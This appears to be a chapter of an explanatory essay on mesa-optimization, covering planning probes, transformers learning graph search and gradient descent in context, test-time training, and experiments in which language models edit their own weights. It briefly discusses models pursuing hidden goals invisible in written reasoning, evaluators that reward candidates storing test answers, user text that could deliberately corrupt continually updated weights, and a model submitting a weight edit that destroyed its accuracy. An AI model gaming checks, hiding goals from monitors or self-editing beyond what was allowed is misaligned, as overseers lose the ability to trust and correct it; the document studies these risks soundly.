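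Such evidence is easy to overread because, as Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice*, a probe may find an unchosen option by identifying the chosen one and eliminating it. In matched worlds designed to prevent this, Sion's probe was right 52.1% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. This doesn't show that the model represents no alternatives, because another probe might succeed. Even a positive result would leave open whether the model had computed the alternative's consequences or used them in its choice.

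A language model can carry out several steps of reasoning in a single pass. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a small set of internal concepts that a model is ready to put into words. When these concepts are suppressed, the model still writes fluently but struggles with complex internal reasoning. Anthropic reports that when Claude gets a multi-step mathematics problem, the intermediate steps appear among these concepts in the right order. This is good evidence that the model calculates in stages, but a calculation can have many stages without comparing options.

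A useful test would be an experiment like Cruz's on Leela, which disrupted the later part of one line of play and checked whether the network switched to the other. Claude's "rabbit" and "habit" would be natural candidates for such a test. Without a result of this kind, there is good evidence that a language model's forward pass looks ahead in some cases, but it is not established that the forward pass is an optimizer in the 2019 sense.

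Ordinary training may also give a model little reason to plan. While the model learns to predict text, the training software supplies the true next word regardless of the model's guess. If it predicts "a" before "accountant", it still receives "an" and can continue from there. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model trained on its own output may face more pressure to plan ahead, because it has to continue from its own mistakes.

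### Learning to search on the page

A model can also spread a search over many passes by writing down its steps, so the earlier objection that a transformer needs a separate copy of each step within one pass doesn't apply.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that gradient training can produce such a search under restricted conditions. The task is to find a path through a network of one-way links. The transformer learns depth-first search, in which it moves to a place it hasn't visited or, if there is none, goes back one step and tries another way.

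Suppose the links are A to B, A to C and C to D, and the goal is to get from A to D. Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer transformer needs two attention heads in its second layer. One gives a high score, say 2, to each place the current one leads to, but cancels that score if the place is already in the text. The other gives a lower score, say 1, to the place the search came from. At A, both B and C score 2, so the model may write B. B leads nowhere, so A has the highest score, 1, and the model writes A again. B's score is now cancelled, so the model writes C and then D. The full text is A, B, A, C, D, including the dead end.

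This model chooses blindly among unvisited places, since it uses the goal only to know when to stop. More layers allow it to look ahead. For every *k* of 3 or more, Ma and Sojoudi show that a transformer with *k* layers can have a look-ahead horizon of

1 + 2^(*k* − 3)

steps. Three layers give a horizon of 2, five give 5 and ten give 129. The growth is exponential because a layer that knows what lies within four steps of every place can combine those records to find what lies within eight. If the goal is within the horizon through an unvisited place, the model goes to such a place.

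The horizon describes what a model can do with weights that Ma and Sojoudi chose by hand. It doesn't show that training would find those weights. The construction also lets each token read later tokens, which ordinary language models don't allow. It checks only whether the goal is within reach, so it may not take the shortest path.

The paper has a separate proof about training the two-layer model. In this proof, the first layer is fixed in advance and only part of the second is trained, starting from small, specially patterned values. The training examples all use one graph shape, with its labels shuffled in every possible way, and each includes a correct search with its returns from dead ends. Under these assumptions, the model learns to make valid moves on every graph of the same size, including shapes that never appeared in training. In a test on 300 random graphs with 16 places, the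 errors shrank at the predicted rates.

So gradient descent can teach a transformer a general search procedure, at least if the training examples demonstrate it. The result doesn't show that a model would discover search from examples containing only questions and answers.

### Search in a reasoning model's answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before a final answer, and they can search this way without their developers demonstrating every search. Suppose a user asks for two whole numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. The model may write that 4 and 6 give 24, which is too high, and that 2 and 8 give 16, which is too low. It then tries 3 and 7, gets 21 and returns that pair. The model has proposed candidates, tested them against a stated condition and discarded two. Its weights don't change during this process, but it can read its earlier attempts on each pass.

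Reinforcement learning can encourage a language model to test candidate answers without rewarding the reasoning itself. The developer has the model answer a problem many times, and a checker rewards each correct final answer. Suppose the model answers immediately in 50 attempts and gets 10 right, and tests candidates first in another 50 and gets 30 right. Three quarters of the rewarded attempts then contain testing. Training makes the tokens in the rewarded attempts more likely, including those in which the model checks a result or gives up on an option.

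The text might still report a decision the model made elsewhere. When the Anthropic team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying. Internally, one path had estimated a sum near 92 while another worked out that the last digit was 5. The model gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have been the computation that produced the answer.

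Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is a better candidate for search. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes to look for the final answer in models' internal values while the models wrote their reasoning. The probes usually found precise signals only near the end. On some tasks, particularly those that depend more on meaning than on explicit steps, the early values gave a rough hint of the answer. But answers based on these hints were less accurate than direct answers with no written reasoning, and even further below the answers models gave after finishing their reasoning. The models evidently had not worked out the solution before they began to write.

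This shows that computation happens during the writing, but some of it may not be visible in the text. A transformer also reuses the internal values it computed for earlier text, so the words are only the visible part of its memory. A researcher can test whether the words matter by changing them. If the researcher edits the model's line about 3 and 7 to give a product of 20, and the model rejects the pair and keeps looking, the written check is part of the search. If it still answers 3 and 7, it may have found the answer another way or detected the mistake, and the researcher would need further tests to tell which.

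A language model, together with the text it writes, is an optimizer when it generates alternatives, evaluates them and uses the results to choose what it returns. A long answer doesn't always involve this kind of search. Adding 36 and 59 column by column takes several steps, but each step has one correct continuation, so the model compares no alternatives. If training taught the model to search, the model and its text also fit the description of a mesa-optimizer, and the mesa-objective is whatever the model's checks test. A model trained to write code that passes a set of tests may check whether the code will pass or whether it does what the user wants, and good tests make it hard to tell which.

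Where the search happens affects how easily people can monitor it. Hanna and Ameisen raise the concern that a model with strong internal planning could pursue a hidden goal without leaving signs in its written reasoning, although they saw little complex planning in Qwen-3.

### Search by the program around the model

Engineers can also leave the model as it is and write the search themselves. In best-of-*n* sampling, mentioned earlier, a program keeps the highest-scoring of *n* answers. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being right, ten answers give an 89% chance that at least one is (1 − 0.8¹⁰). This helps only if the scorer can recognize the right answer. If it picks at random, the chance of returning a right answer stays at 20%. Choosing one answer in ten adds at most about 3.3 bits of selection, and the rest of the selection comes from the model's training.

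Tree search compares partial answers instead of finished ones. Suppose a solution has four steps, the model proposes three ways to take each step, and the program keeps the best two partial solutions each time. The program scores 3 partial solutions at the first step and 6 at each of the next three, for a total of 21, while trying everything would mean scoring 81 complete solutions. However, an inaccurate score at an early step can make the program discard the only path to the right answer.

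AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, runs a longer loop. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that measures how good a program is. Language models propose changes, the system runs the changed programs through the evaluator, and it stores the better ones in a database from which it draws examples for later prompts. This resembles natural selection, except that the variations are far from random because a model trained on a great deal of code suggests them. Since the prompts contain earlier programs, the model can also learn from these examples while its weights stay fixed, as the next section discusses.

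In all three methods, an engineer wrote the selection procedure, so the whole program is an optimizer but its search isn't a mesa-optimizer. The program would still search if its proposals came from any other source, even a random one, though much less effectively. A reasoning model may also run its own search in the text of each proposal.

| Setup | Where candidates compete | Optimizer in the 2019 sense? |
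|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | Nowhere that researchers have established | Not shown, though some models look ahead |
| Written steps of a fixed procedure | Nowhere | No |
| Written reasoning that tries and rejects options | In the text, over many passes | The model with its text, if the checks determine the answer |
| Best-of-*n* sampling | In the outer program | The program with its scorer |
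| Tree search over partial answers | In the outer program | The program with its scorer |
| AlphaEvolve-style loop | In the outer program, over many rounds | The program with its evaluator |

An outer program has an objective that people can read and replace, which makes it easier to inspect than a model's own checks. It also selects strongly for whatever the evaluator measures. Suppose an engineer wants a fast sorting program, and the evaluator times each candidate on the same ten lists and checks the results. A candidate that has stored the ten sorted lists would beat any program that actually sorts them. The model doesn't have to intend to cheat, because the outer program will keep such a candidate even if the model proposes it only once in thousands of attempts.

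## Is learning from examples in the prompt a kind of optimization?

AlphaEvolve puts earlier programs into its prompts because a language model can pick up a pattern from examples while its weights stay fixed. A user who writes "sea → mer, dog → chien, house →" will probably get "maison", although the prompt never mentions French. Researchers call this in-context learning, which *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes as a frozen model performing a new task from a few input-output pairs in its prompt.

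One explanation is that the network fits a small model to the examples during the forward pass, by steps like those of gradient descent, and then applies it to the last input. Such a network would be running an optimization process even though its weights don't change. The evidence is strong for small transformers on simple problems and weak for large language models.

### A gradient step inside an attention layer

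Suppose the prompt pairs the input 1 with the output 2 and the input 2 with the output 4, then asks about the input 3. A learner could fit the formula *y* = *wx*, starting from *w* = 0, with half the summed squared error as its loss:

½ × [(*w* − 2)² + (2*w* − 4)²]

At *w* = 0 the loss is 10 and the slope is −10. One gradient descent step with a step size of 0.1 moves *w* to 1, so the learner predicts 3 for the input 3.

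An attention head can reach the same answer without storing *w*. The head computes a key and a value at each example and a query at the position that needs an answer. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, multiplies each value by its score, and adds up the results. If the keys are the inputs, the values are the outputs and the head scales the total by 0.1, it computes

0.1 × (2·1·3 + 4·2·3) = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3

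The answers agree because the order of the multiplications doesn't matter. Gradient descent adds up the products of inputs and outputs (2 + 8 = 10), scales the total to get *w* = 1, and multiplies by 3 at the end, while the head multiplies each term by 3 before adding them up.

A second layer can take a second step if the first layer has also computed predictions for the examples. The same sum gives 1 at the first example and 2 at the second, which are the outputs that *w* = 1 predicts. Subtracting them from the true outputs leaves errors of 1 and 2. The second layer then computes 0.1 × (1·1·3 + 2·2·3) = 1.5 and adds it to the first layer's prediction of 3, which gives 4.5. Ordinary gradient descent moves *w* to 1.5 on its second step and also predicts 4.5. A third layer would give 5.25, and further layers would approach 6, the answer for *w* = 2.

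This head uses linear attention, while ordinary transformers apply a function called softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Here softmax turns the scores of 3 and 6 into shares of about 5% and 95%, so the head would return about 3.9. It could not return 6, because no average of 2 and 4 is greater than 4. A softmax head used in this way mostly copies the output of the best-matching example.

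### Small transformers that learned the step

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out this construction and tested whether training would find it. They trained a single layer of linear attention on a stream of regression problems. A typical problem had ten examples, each input consisted of ten numbers, and every problem had its own random rule linking inputs to outputs. The training objective was to predict the output for one more input.

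The trained layer made the same average error as one step of gradient descent with the best step size. After correcting for scale, the researchers found that its weights approximately matched the constructed ones, and a layer with weights halfway between the two performed just as well. On inputs from a wider range than in training, the trained layer's error grew in the same way as gradient descent's. This is stronger evidence than a probe could provide because it compares the weights themselves. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) offers a reason for the match by proving that a single layer of linear attention can't do better than one such step.

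Deeper networks generally do better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a faster variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps. For a five-layer network, they had to tune two numbers per layer. The match was weaker for networks with softmax and other standard transformer components, and it required slight changes to the architecture.

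The original set-up also put each input and its output together at one position, unlike a language model's prompt. When the researchers separated them, a two-layer network learned to bring each pair together in its first layer and take one gradient step in its second. Training took about ten times as long, and it succeeded only when the first layer used softmax.

### Networks trained to predict the next element

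A network trained only on small regression problems can be expected to learn regression. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) used a training setup closer to that of language models. Its transformers learned to predict the next element of artificial sequences in which a rule turns each state into the next. Some rules were linear and others nonlinear, and some sequences included only part of each state.

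The researchers expected a network to treat each pair of neighbouring elements as an example, with the first as the input and the second as the output, and to fit a rule to these examples. In standard seven-layer transformers, a probe could recover the previous element almost perfectly from the output of the first layer, so the network does combine information from neighbouring elements. Other probes predicted the next element better from deeper layers and from longer sequences, as they should if each layer improves the fit.

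They also tested whether softmax attention was behaving like linear attention by replacing one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When the elements contained enough numbers, replacing any layer after the first did little harm. The replacement failed in the first layer, where the network uses softmax to copy neighbours precisely.

Finally, transformers with three and seven layers had almost the same error at every sequence length as three and seven steps, respectively, of an optimization algorithm. The researchers had derived the algorithm beforehand and tuned it to predict well, without reference to the transformers. This match is better evidence than the probe results, which would fit any method that refines an answer layer by layer. It is weaker than the evidence from the one-layer case, where the weights matched too, because different algorithms can make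 similar errors.

The trained networks could also solve regression problems they had not been trained on, but not very well. The two examples from before, written in a row, are 1, 2, 2, 4. A network that pairs every element with the next one gets 1 → 2, 2 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the middle pair is false. The best weight for these three pairs is about 1.6 instead of 2. The error also briefly rises with the first few examples before it falls, a pattern known from large language models too. Von Oswald and colleagues attributed this pattern to such false pairs.

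### Gradient descent or another method?

A small model can be fitted without iterative steps. For the two examples, the best weight is the sum of the products (10) divided by the sum of the squared inputs (1 + 4 = 5), which is 2. Statisticians call this method least squares.

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared trained transformers with several textbook methods on problems with eight input numbers. One-layer transformers were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and those with eight or more were closest to plain least squares.

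When the researchers added noise to the outputs, the networks' answers matched those of Bayesian inference, which starts with beliefs about which rules are likely and revises them using the examples. If the noise is as large as the expected spread of *w*, the best estimate in the two-example problem is 10 ÷ (5 + 1), or about 1.67. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives the same number, so for these problems a network that minimizes a penalized error produces the same outputs as one that does Bayesian inference.

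| Method | Answer for the input 3 |
|---|---|
| One gradient step | 3 |
| Copy the best-matching example's output | 4 |
| Two gradient steps | 4.5 |
| Bayesian estimate, with noise as large as the spread of *w* | 5 |
| Least squares | 6 |

Akyürek and colleagues used probes to get some indication of how the networks reached their answers. The sum of products (10 in the example) became readable around layer 7, and the fitted weight around layer 12. The researchers called this evidence preliminary and didn't alter these values to see whether the answers changed. A match with least squares doesn't show that a network searches, because a network that computes 10 and divides by 5 tries no candidate weights, just like the program in the third section that solved its problem by algebra.

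### What large language models do

The regression experiments show that some transformers can run gradient descent in a forward pass. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish this from whether models trained on ordinary text do so, which they tested mainly on LLaMa-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights.

One objection to calling this learning gradient descent is that reordering the examples in a prompt changes a language model's answers, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. In one experiment, LLaMa's answers varied more with the order of the examples in its prompt than the answers of a copy trained on the same examples, even when the copy was trained on one example at a time.

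This argument rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, but an approximate match is still possible. A language model reads from left to right, so the computation at the first example's position can't use the second example. In the two-layer calculation above, this changes the answer from 4.5 to 4.74. If the examples don't lie exactly on a line, the result also depends on their order.

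Shen and colleagues also point out that the constructed key and query weights would be more than 99.99% zeros in a model of LLaMa's size, while LLaMa's actual weights are much less sparse. This objection seems weaker, because the calculation depends only on products of weight matrices, and matrices with few zeros can have the same products as sparse ones.

In their main experiment, they gave LLaMa between one and eight examples in its prompt, then trained copies of it on the same examples by gradient descent. The ten most likely next tokens from the prompted and trained models overlapped less than those from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. The prompted model was also usually more accurate. On news classification, training on eight examples gave an accuracy of 42%, and even 512 examples raised it only to 69%. The researchers suggest that a prompted model may recognize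 a task it already knows, as a model that has read a lot of French would in the translation example.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a prompt works like retraining the whole model. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the network fits a small model in its internal values. Shen and colleagues retrained a single layer's value weights as a stand-in for this small model, and that didn't match learning from the prompt either, but they couldn't test every part of the network where such a model might be.

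*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the best-known claim about retraining, Dai and colleagues' report that prompting and training changed a language model's internal values in similar directions. One of the original measures could give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25 because of how it rescaled them. On a corrected measure, where 1 would mean identical directions, a trained model scored 0.17 on one dataset and an untrained network scored 0.18. An untrained network can't learn from its prompt, so learning can't explain the similarity. On a second measure, the trained model scored higher than the untrained ones on three of five datasets, but most of the scores were low.

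### Copying and recognizing tasks

Another explanation is that the model copies from similar earlier text instead of fitting a model in steps. An induction head finds an earlier place in the text that resembles the present one and copies what came next. If the text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr", the head raises the probability of "Dursley". Von Oswald and colleagues found this explanation less convincing for their sequences, because the error of a method that looks up similar examples grew with the length of each element's list of numbers, while the error of least squares barely changed. The explanation may fit language better, because exact repetition is common there.

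Another possible mechanism is the function vector, a compact internal code for a task such as "translate into French". A few attention heads carry this code to the position where the model produces its answer. *When Context Sticks* (2026) reports that Yin and Steinhardt compared these heads with induction heads in several language models and found that larger models rely mainly on the function-vector heads. Induction heads may be a step toward function-vector heads during training. Recognizing a task this way does not require measuring errors or taking steps to reduce them.

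The Bayesian account treats in-context learning as inferring which of many possible tasks produced the examples. It describes what a good answer is, but not how the network computes it. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) proposes testing this account on artificial tasks where researchers can calculate the exact Bayesian answer, including how strongly the examples favour one type of rule over another. The paper criticises the work on gradient descent because showing that a transformer can run a learning algorithm doesn't show that its inferences are quantitatively Bayesian.

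Work on the gradient account also continues. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends it to classification with softmax attention, though its subtitle says only that transformers "may" learn this way. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), a linear-attention model learns to output successive weights, so for the two-example problem it would give 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The training data demonstrate these steps, much as Ma and Sojoudi's demonstrated searches through a graph. *High-Dimensional Statistics* calls the idea that each layer performs one gradient step a "still-debated hypothesis."

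### Fitting a model is different from planning

Suppose the numbers in the two-example problem are road lengths and tolls. A network that fits *w* works out a toll of 2 per kilometre and predicts 6 for a 3-kilometre road. It searches over possible tolls per kilometre, and its objective is the error on tolls already paid, which does not depend on which road the driver takes. A planner would use the prediction to compare this road with another and choose the cheaper one.

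A system can learn without choosing among options, and vice versa. A network can learn to predict tolls without choosing a road, and the planner from the first section compared routes using prices that someone had typed in. An agent can also do both. The network that played the two levers with frozen weights had to work out from recent rewards which lever was better before it could choose that lever.

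A generous reading of the 2019 definition covers fitting, since a value of *w* is a kind of strategy for predicting. But a layer that takes a gradient step computes the slope of the error without computing the error itself, so it is doubtful that the layer represents its objective explicitly. A single step from a fixed starting point is also a very small search. Deeper networks that improve the same fit repeatedly come closer to meeting the definition.

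### Two uses of "mesa-optimization"

Hubinger and colleagues put no limit on what a mesa-optimizer searches over, but their safety concerns were mostly about systems that act. von Oswald and colleagues adopted the term to emphasize that the fitting mechanism came from training rather than being built in. Later designs such as *MesaNet* (2025) build the mechanism in.

Both uses follow the 2019 wording, so a result about one can easily be mistaken for a result about the other. A commenter in a forum discussion of the 2022 paper called it "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice." That is defensible for learned curve-fitting, but the paper contains no evidence about networks that compare plans. Negative results can be misread in the same way. *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, a sceptical review of two papers on the subject, began with the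 hope of finding an accidental mesa-optimizer "in the wild". Even if such claims about gradient descent all failed, the Sokoban network would still compare routes.

The mesa-objective also means something different in each case. When the 2023 networks counted 2 → 2 as an example, they were minimizing error on the wrong pairs, so their objective differed from the one a user would want for a regression problem, and they made a poor prediction. A planner with the wrong objective can carry out a sequence of actions towards it, as the CoinRun agent appeared to do when it ran past the coin.

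## What changes when a model updates its weights during use?

A network that fits a rule to the examples in its prompt does so with frozen weights. In test-time training, the software around a model changes some of its weights while the model handles an input. The update has the same form as a training step:

new weights = old weights − (step size × slope of a self-supervised loss on the current input)

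A self-supervised loss needs no labels because it takes the correct answers from the input itself. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) traces the method to a 2020 paper on image classifiers by Yu Sun and co-authors. Sun's software rotated each new image, trained the network to predict the rotation, and then used the updated network to classify the image. Nobody had to label the rotation, since the software had applied it itself. Text is even more convenient, because each token is the correct answer when the network predicts what follows the tokens before it.

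### A weight that changes as the model reads

Suppose a model predicts the next number in a sequence by multiplying the current number by a weight *w*. Training set *w* to 2.5. The model reads 1, 2, 4. The loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.1.

After the 1, the model predicts 2.5. The next number is 2, so the slope is 0.5 and *w* moves to 2.45. After the 2, it predicts 4.9, and the next number is 4. The slope is now 1.8, and *w* moves to 2.27. After the 4, the model predicts 9.08. With a frozen weight, it would have predicted 10. The right answer is 8 if the doubling continues.

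Gradient steps programmed by an engineer search for a value of *w* that predicts the numbers already read. The hope is that this value will also predict later numbers.

### From a small learner in one layer to the whole network

Sun and other co-authors later built such a learner into the network. Their TTT layer replaces an attention layer and contains a small model. For each token, the layer computes a key and a value, then takes a gradient step that moves the small model's output for the key closer to the value. It then runs the small model on a query and outputs the result. Researchers call the small model's weights fast weights because they change with every input. All the other weights, called slow weights, stay fixed after training.

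Engineers fix the form of the small model's loss, but the slow weights determine the keys and values, so ordinary training determines what the small model has to store. This partly matches the 2019 idea of a mesa-objective, since engineers wrote the optimizer but gradient descent determined part of what it optimizes.

Two well-known successors changed the update. Titans, from Google, adds momentum, which lets a surprising token keep influencing later updates, and decay, which lets old content fade. MesaNet, whose name comes from mesa-optimization, solves for the weights that best fit all the pairs so far instead of taking one step per token. On the sequence 1, 2, 4, it would go directly to a weight near 2. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, list both among the many designs that share the key-and-value objective.

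TTT-E2E drops the separate objective in each layer. It computes the next-token loss at the end of the network, as in ordinary language-model training, and updates the weights to lower that loss.

Researchers had previously trained a language model in the usual way and then updated it during use, but this gained little. Tandon and colleagues show why. They removed attention from a transformer, so that it saw only the current token, and let it update its weights as it read. It did only slightly better than the same network with frozen weights. Ordinary training looks for weights that do well as they are, but updating during use requires weights that do well after they have changed. They therefore ran the updates during training too and adjusted the starting weights to lower the loss after the updates. As with Universal Planning Networks, the software has to compute gradients through the updates.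 With the new starting weights, the network without attention predicted almost as well as one with full attention on sequences of 128 tokens.

The complete method limits attention to about the last 8,000 tokens and takes one gradient step for roughly every 1,000 tokens, or 128 steps for a 128,000-token text. It updates only some layers in the last quarter of the network, and each of these has a frozen partner layer to protect what the model learned in training. When the model generates text, it also trains on its own output after every 1,000 tokens. These steps push the weights toward predicting what the model has written, whether or not it was right.

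With 3 billion weights, TTT-E2E used longer texts as effectively as full attention did, while two recurrent designs fell behind. It was 2.7 times faster than full attention at 128,000 tokens. Full attention processes the entire text for each new token, whereas TTT-E2E takes the same time per token regardless of the text's length. However, TTT-E2E's weights compress the text and lose some detail.

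### Why full updates cost too much

TTT-E2E requires a model that its developers trained for the purpose. Updating an ordinary model takes a lot of computation. Transformers save the keys and values they have computed for the text so far, and if an update changes the weights that produce them, the software has to process the whole text again. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, estimate that a single update of all the weights on a long text takes as much computation as generating 1.2 times as many tokens, or 120,000 tokens for a 100,000-token document.

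An alternative called qTTT changes only the weights that produce queries. The software reads the document once and saves the keys and values. It then repeatedly picks a short passage at random, computes the next-token loss on it and updates the query weights to reduce that loss. The saved keys and values remain valid throughout.

Updating the queries is meant to fix a problem with attention in long texts. Softmax shares add up to 1, so irrelevant tokens reduce the relevant token's share. If 1,000 irrelevant tokens score within 5 points of the relevant one, its share is at most 13%. With 10,000 such tokens, it is at most 1.5%. More reasoning helps little, because each new token attends to the document with the same weights. Changing the queries can widen the gap between the relevant token's score and the others.

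To test this, Bansal and colleagues hid a one-line bug in up to 10,000 lines of code. Extra reasoning helped when the code was short but hardly at all when it was long, while spending the same amount of computation on qTTT kept improving the results. On two sets of long-document tasks, qTTT raised the scores of a model with 4 billion weights by an average of 12.6 and 14.1 points.

The objective in qTTT is to predict the document, and the user's question doesn't appear in the loss. Training a model to predict a body of code better also seems to make it better at finding things in that code, but this is an empirical regularity and could fail for some questions.

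### Updating in larger pieces

Work from 2026 has tried to reduce the computation these updates need. In June, Ouyang and colleagues introduced a method that adapts one matrix in each of several layers. It fits the matrix so that its output at one token predicts the layer's internal state at the next. After reading a prompt, the software uses at most the last 8,192 tokens to solve for the change by least squares, with a penalty on large changes. With a penalty of 1, the same calculation would change the weight in the toy sequence from 2.5 to 2.08 in one step.

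Models need some additional training before they can usefully update their weights during use. After that training, four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights scored 2.9 to 4.1 points higher than their released versions on a test of long-text skills. An earlier method with the same extra data and computation brought no gain, so the additional training alone doesn't explain the result.

*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (August 2026) addresses another bottleneck. Computers are fastest when they process many tokens at once, but in the toy sequence the second correction depends on the first. Computing both corrections at the starting weight gives 2.25 instead of 2.27. Chunk-wise methods accept this small error to process hundreds of tokens at a time. Some also average the momentum over the whole chunk, which loses the order of its tokens.

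The August method keeps the first shortcut and removes the second. Its momentum and decay factors are single numbers for each token, so the software can calculate in advance how much of each token's correction will remain at the end of the chunk. It then adds up all the corrections at once, with exactly the same result as applying them in order. Models with up to 1.3 billion weights found a hidden passkey more than 90% of the time in texts eight times as long as those in training. They only matched earlier methods in ordinary language modelling, so the benefit is mainly in retrieval.

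### Are fast weights weights or memory?

In one respect the question has no answer, because the same computation can be described either as updating the weights or as keeping the starting weights and attending over the training data. Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, review the classic result that the output of a linear layer trained by gradient descent equals the output of its starting weights plus a form of attention over everything it was trained on.

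In the toy sequence, the software could leave *w* at 2.5 and store two notes instead, each with the input and the size of the correction: (1, −0.05) and (2, −0.09). To predict what follows 4, it would compute

2.5 × 4 − 0.05 × 1 × 4 − 0.09 × 2 × 4 = 10 − 0.2 − 0.72 = 9.08

The updated weight of 2.27 gives the same answer. The list of notes grows with the text, while the weight stays a single number that can't store each correction separately.

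How long weight changes last seems to matter more than the fact that they happen. Ouyang and colleagues restore the original weight matrix after each test item, and TTT-E2E begins every text from the same trained weights. Fast weights that reset like this act as memory for one conversation. A developer who tests the model before release tests the same starting weights and update rule that every user gets.

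Suppose instead that the toy model keeps its weight of 2.27, and the next user's sequence is 1, 3, 9. The model's first prediction is now 2.27, when the right answer is 3 and the tested weight would have given 2.5. One user's text has made the model slightly worse for another, and someone could write a text to do this deliberately. The developer's tests describe the weights on the day of release, so they describe the product less accurately as the software keeps training it on users' text.

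### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

Test-time training can also devote a great deal of computation to one hard problem. The training signal comes from a checker that scores the model's attempts. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in the formal language Lean, solved three of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad this way, training for up to three days on some of them.

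Reinforcement learning can't start from a problem the model never solves, because there is no success to reinforce. Suppose a model proves a theorem once in a million attempts but proves an easier variant, such as a special case, once in a hundred. On average, 10,000 attempts would yield about 100 proofs of the variant and almost certainly none of the theorem. AlphaProof therefore generates many variants and trains on those it can prove. As it improves, it can prove harder variants and may eventually prove the original.

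TTT-Discover, a method from 2026, applies the idea to problems with a numerical score, such as making a program run faster. Its training puts most weight on the best attempts, because a discovery needs only one excellent answer, whereas a product has to do well on average. Suppose one version of the model always scores 7, and another scores 10 once in 20 attempts and 5 otherwise. The second has a lower average, 5.25, but in 100 attempts it has a 99.4% chance of scoring 10 at least once.

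These systems run one search inside another. The model searches for a proof or program, while training searches for weights that make good attempts more likely. Both searches use the checker's results on a single problem. Afterwards, the developer can discard the adapted weights and keep the proof or program. The result is only as reliable as the checker. Lean is a reliable checker for proofs, but a timing test is less reliable because a program could pass it by storing the answers.

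### A model that edits its own weights

Two preprints from November 2026 do without gradients during use. In both, a language model changes weights by writing code.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a model access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a Python session with gradient computation blocked. The model could run code up to 200 times and request up to 20 runs of itself. In most of these runs, the edited and unedited versions answered the same problems with the same random seeds. The weights the model used to reason stayed fixed during a session, because its edits applied only to the version under test.

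The experiment covered four sizes of Qwen3.5. The model with 2 billion weights made no edits. The 4-billion-weight model made repeated edits and withdrew them only at the end, although the edited version solved nothing in any of 17 tests. The 9-billion-weight model tested its edits on problems it already failed, so the tests could not reveal a drop in accuracy. It submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

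The 27-billion-weight model detected that nearly all of its finished answers were right and that most of its lost marks came from running out of tokens. In one session, it compared its internal states on finished and unfinished answers, then slightly weakened the difference between them in one layer. This raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%, a barely significant gain.

The researchers then added an outside test. Before the model could submit an edit, their software tried it on reserved problems that the model had no access to, and the model decided whether to go ahead. In eight sessions it withdrew five times. The other three sessions produced these edits:

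| Session | Edit | Gain on the reserved problems | Gain on the 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raises a timing setting by 3 in 7 layers | 2.5 points | 0.5 points, not significant |
| 2 | Subtracts a multiple of one measured direction in a late layer | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 8 | Raises the same timing setting by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |

The best result, 63.8%, is a real improvement on 57.2%, with eight answers to each problem and a test the researchers had fixed in advance. But most of the gain seems to come from the model finishing more of its answers. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, a drop about as large as the gain. The model found a good setting for itself, but the evidence doesn't show that it learned any mathematics.

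Fan and colleagues also write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions. Every session started from the base weights, so the edit from session 8 replaced the one from session 2 rather than building on it. The outside test compared each edit with the base model, not with the version in use, and the edit from session 2 scored higher than the one from session 8. The rise therefore depended partly on the order in which the sessions happened to occur.

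In another experiment, the researchers overwrote part of one matrix with noise in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model, and the copy then solved nothing. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and capped its extreme values, along with some in 19 other matrices. The copy recovered to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Changing only the faulty matrix would have brought back 55%. This is good evidence that the model can diagnose a fault in weights, but "repairs itself" is a generous description because an undamaged model repaired a damaged copy.

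The claim that the ability emerges with size is based on one model family and very few sessions per size. Even the largest model withdrew its edit at the token limit that all four sizes shared.

### Edits that build on one another

In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) merged each successful edit into the weights and had the edited model write the next one, which Fan's group had not done. In each of five generations, Qwen3.8-27B, a later model from the same developer, wrote eight candidate edits in separate sessions. The software scored each one on 500 hidden problems, called the gate, and merged the best if it outscored the current model.

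Accuracy on the gate rose by 1.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 points in the first four generations and did not improve in the fifth. On a separate test set not used for selection, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%.

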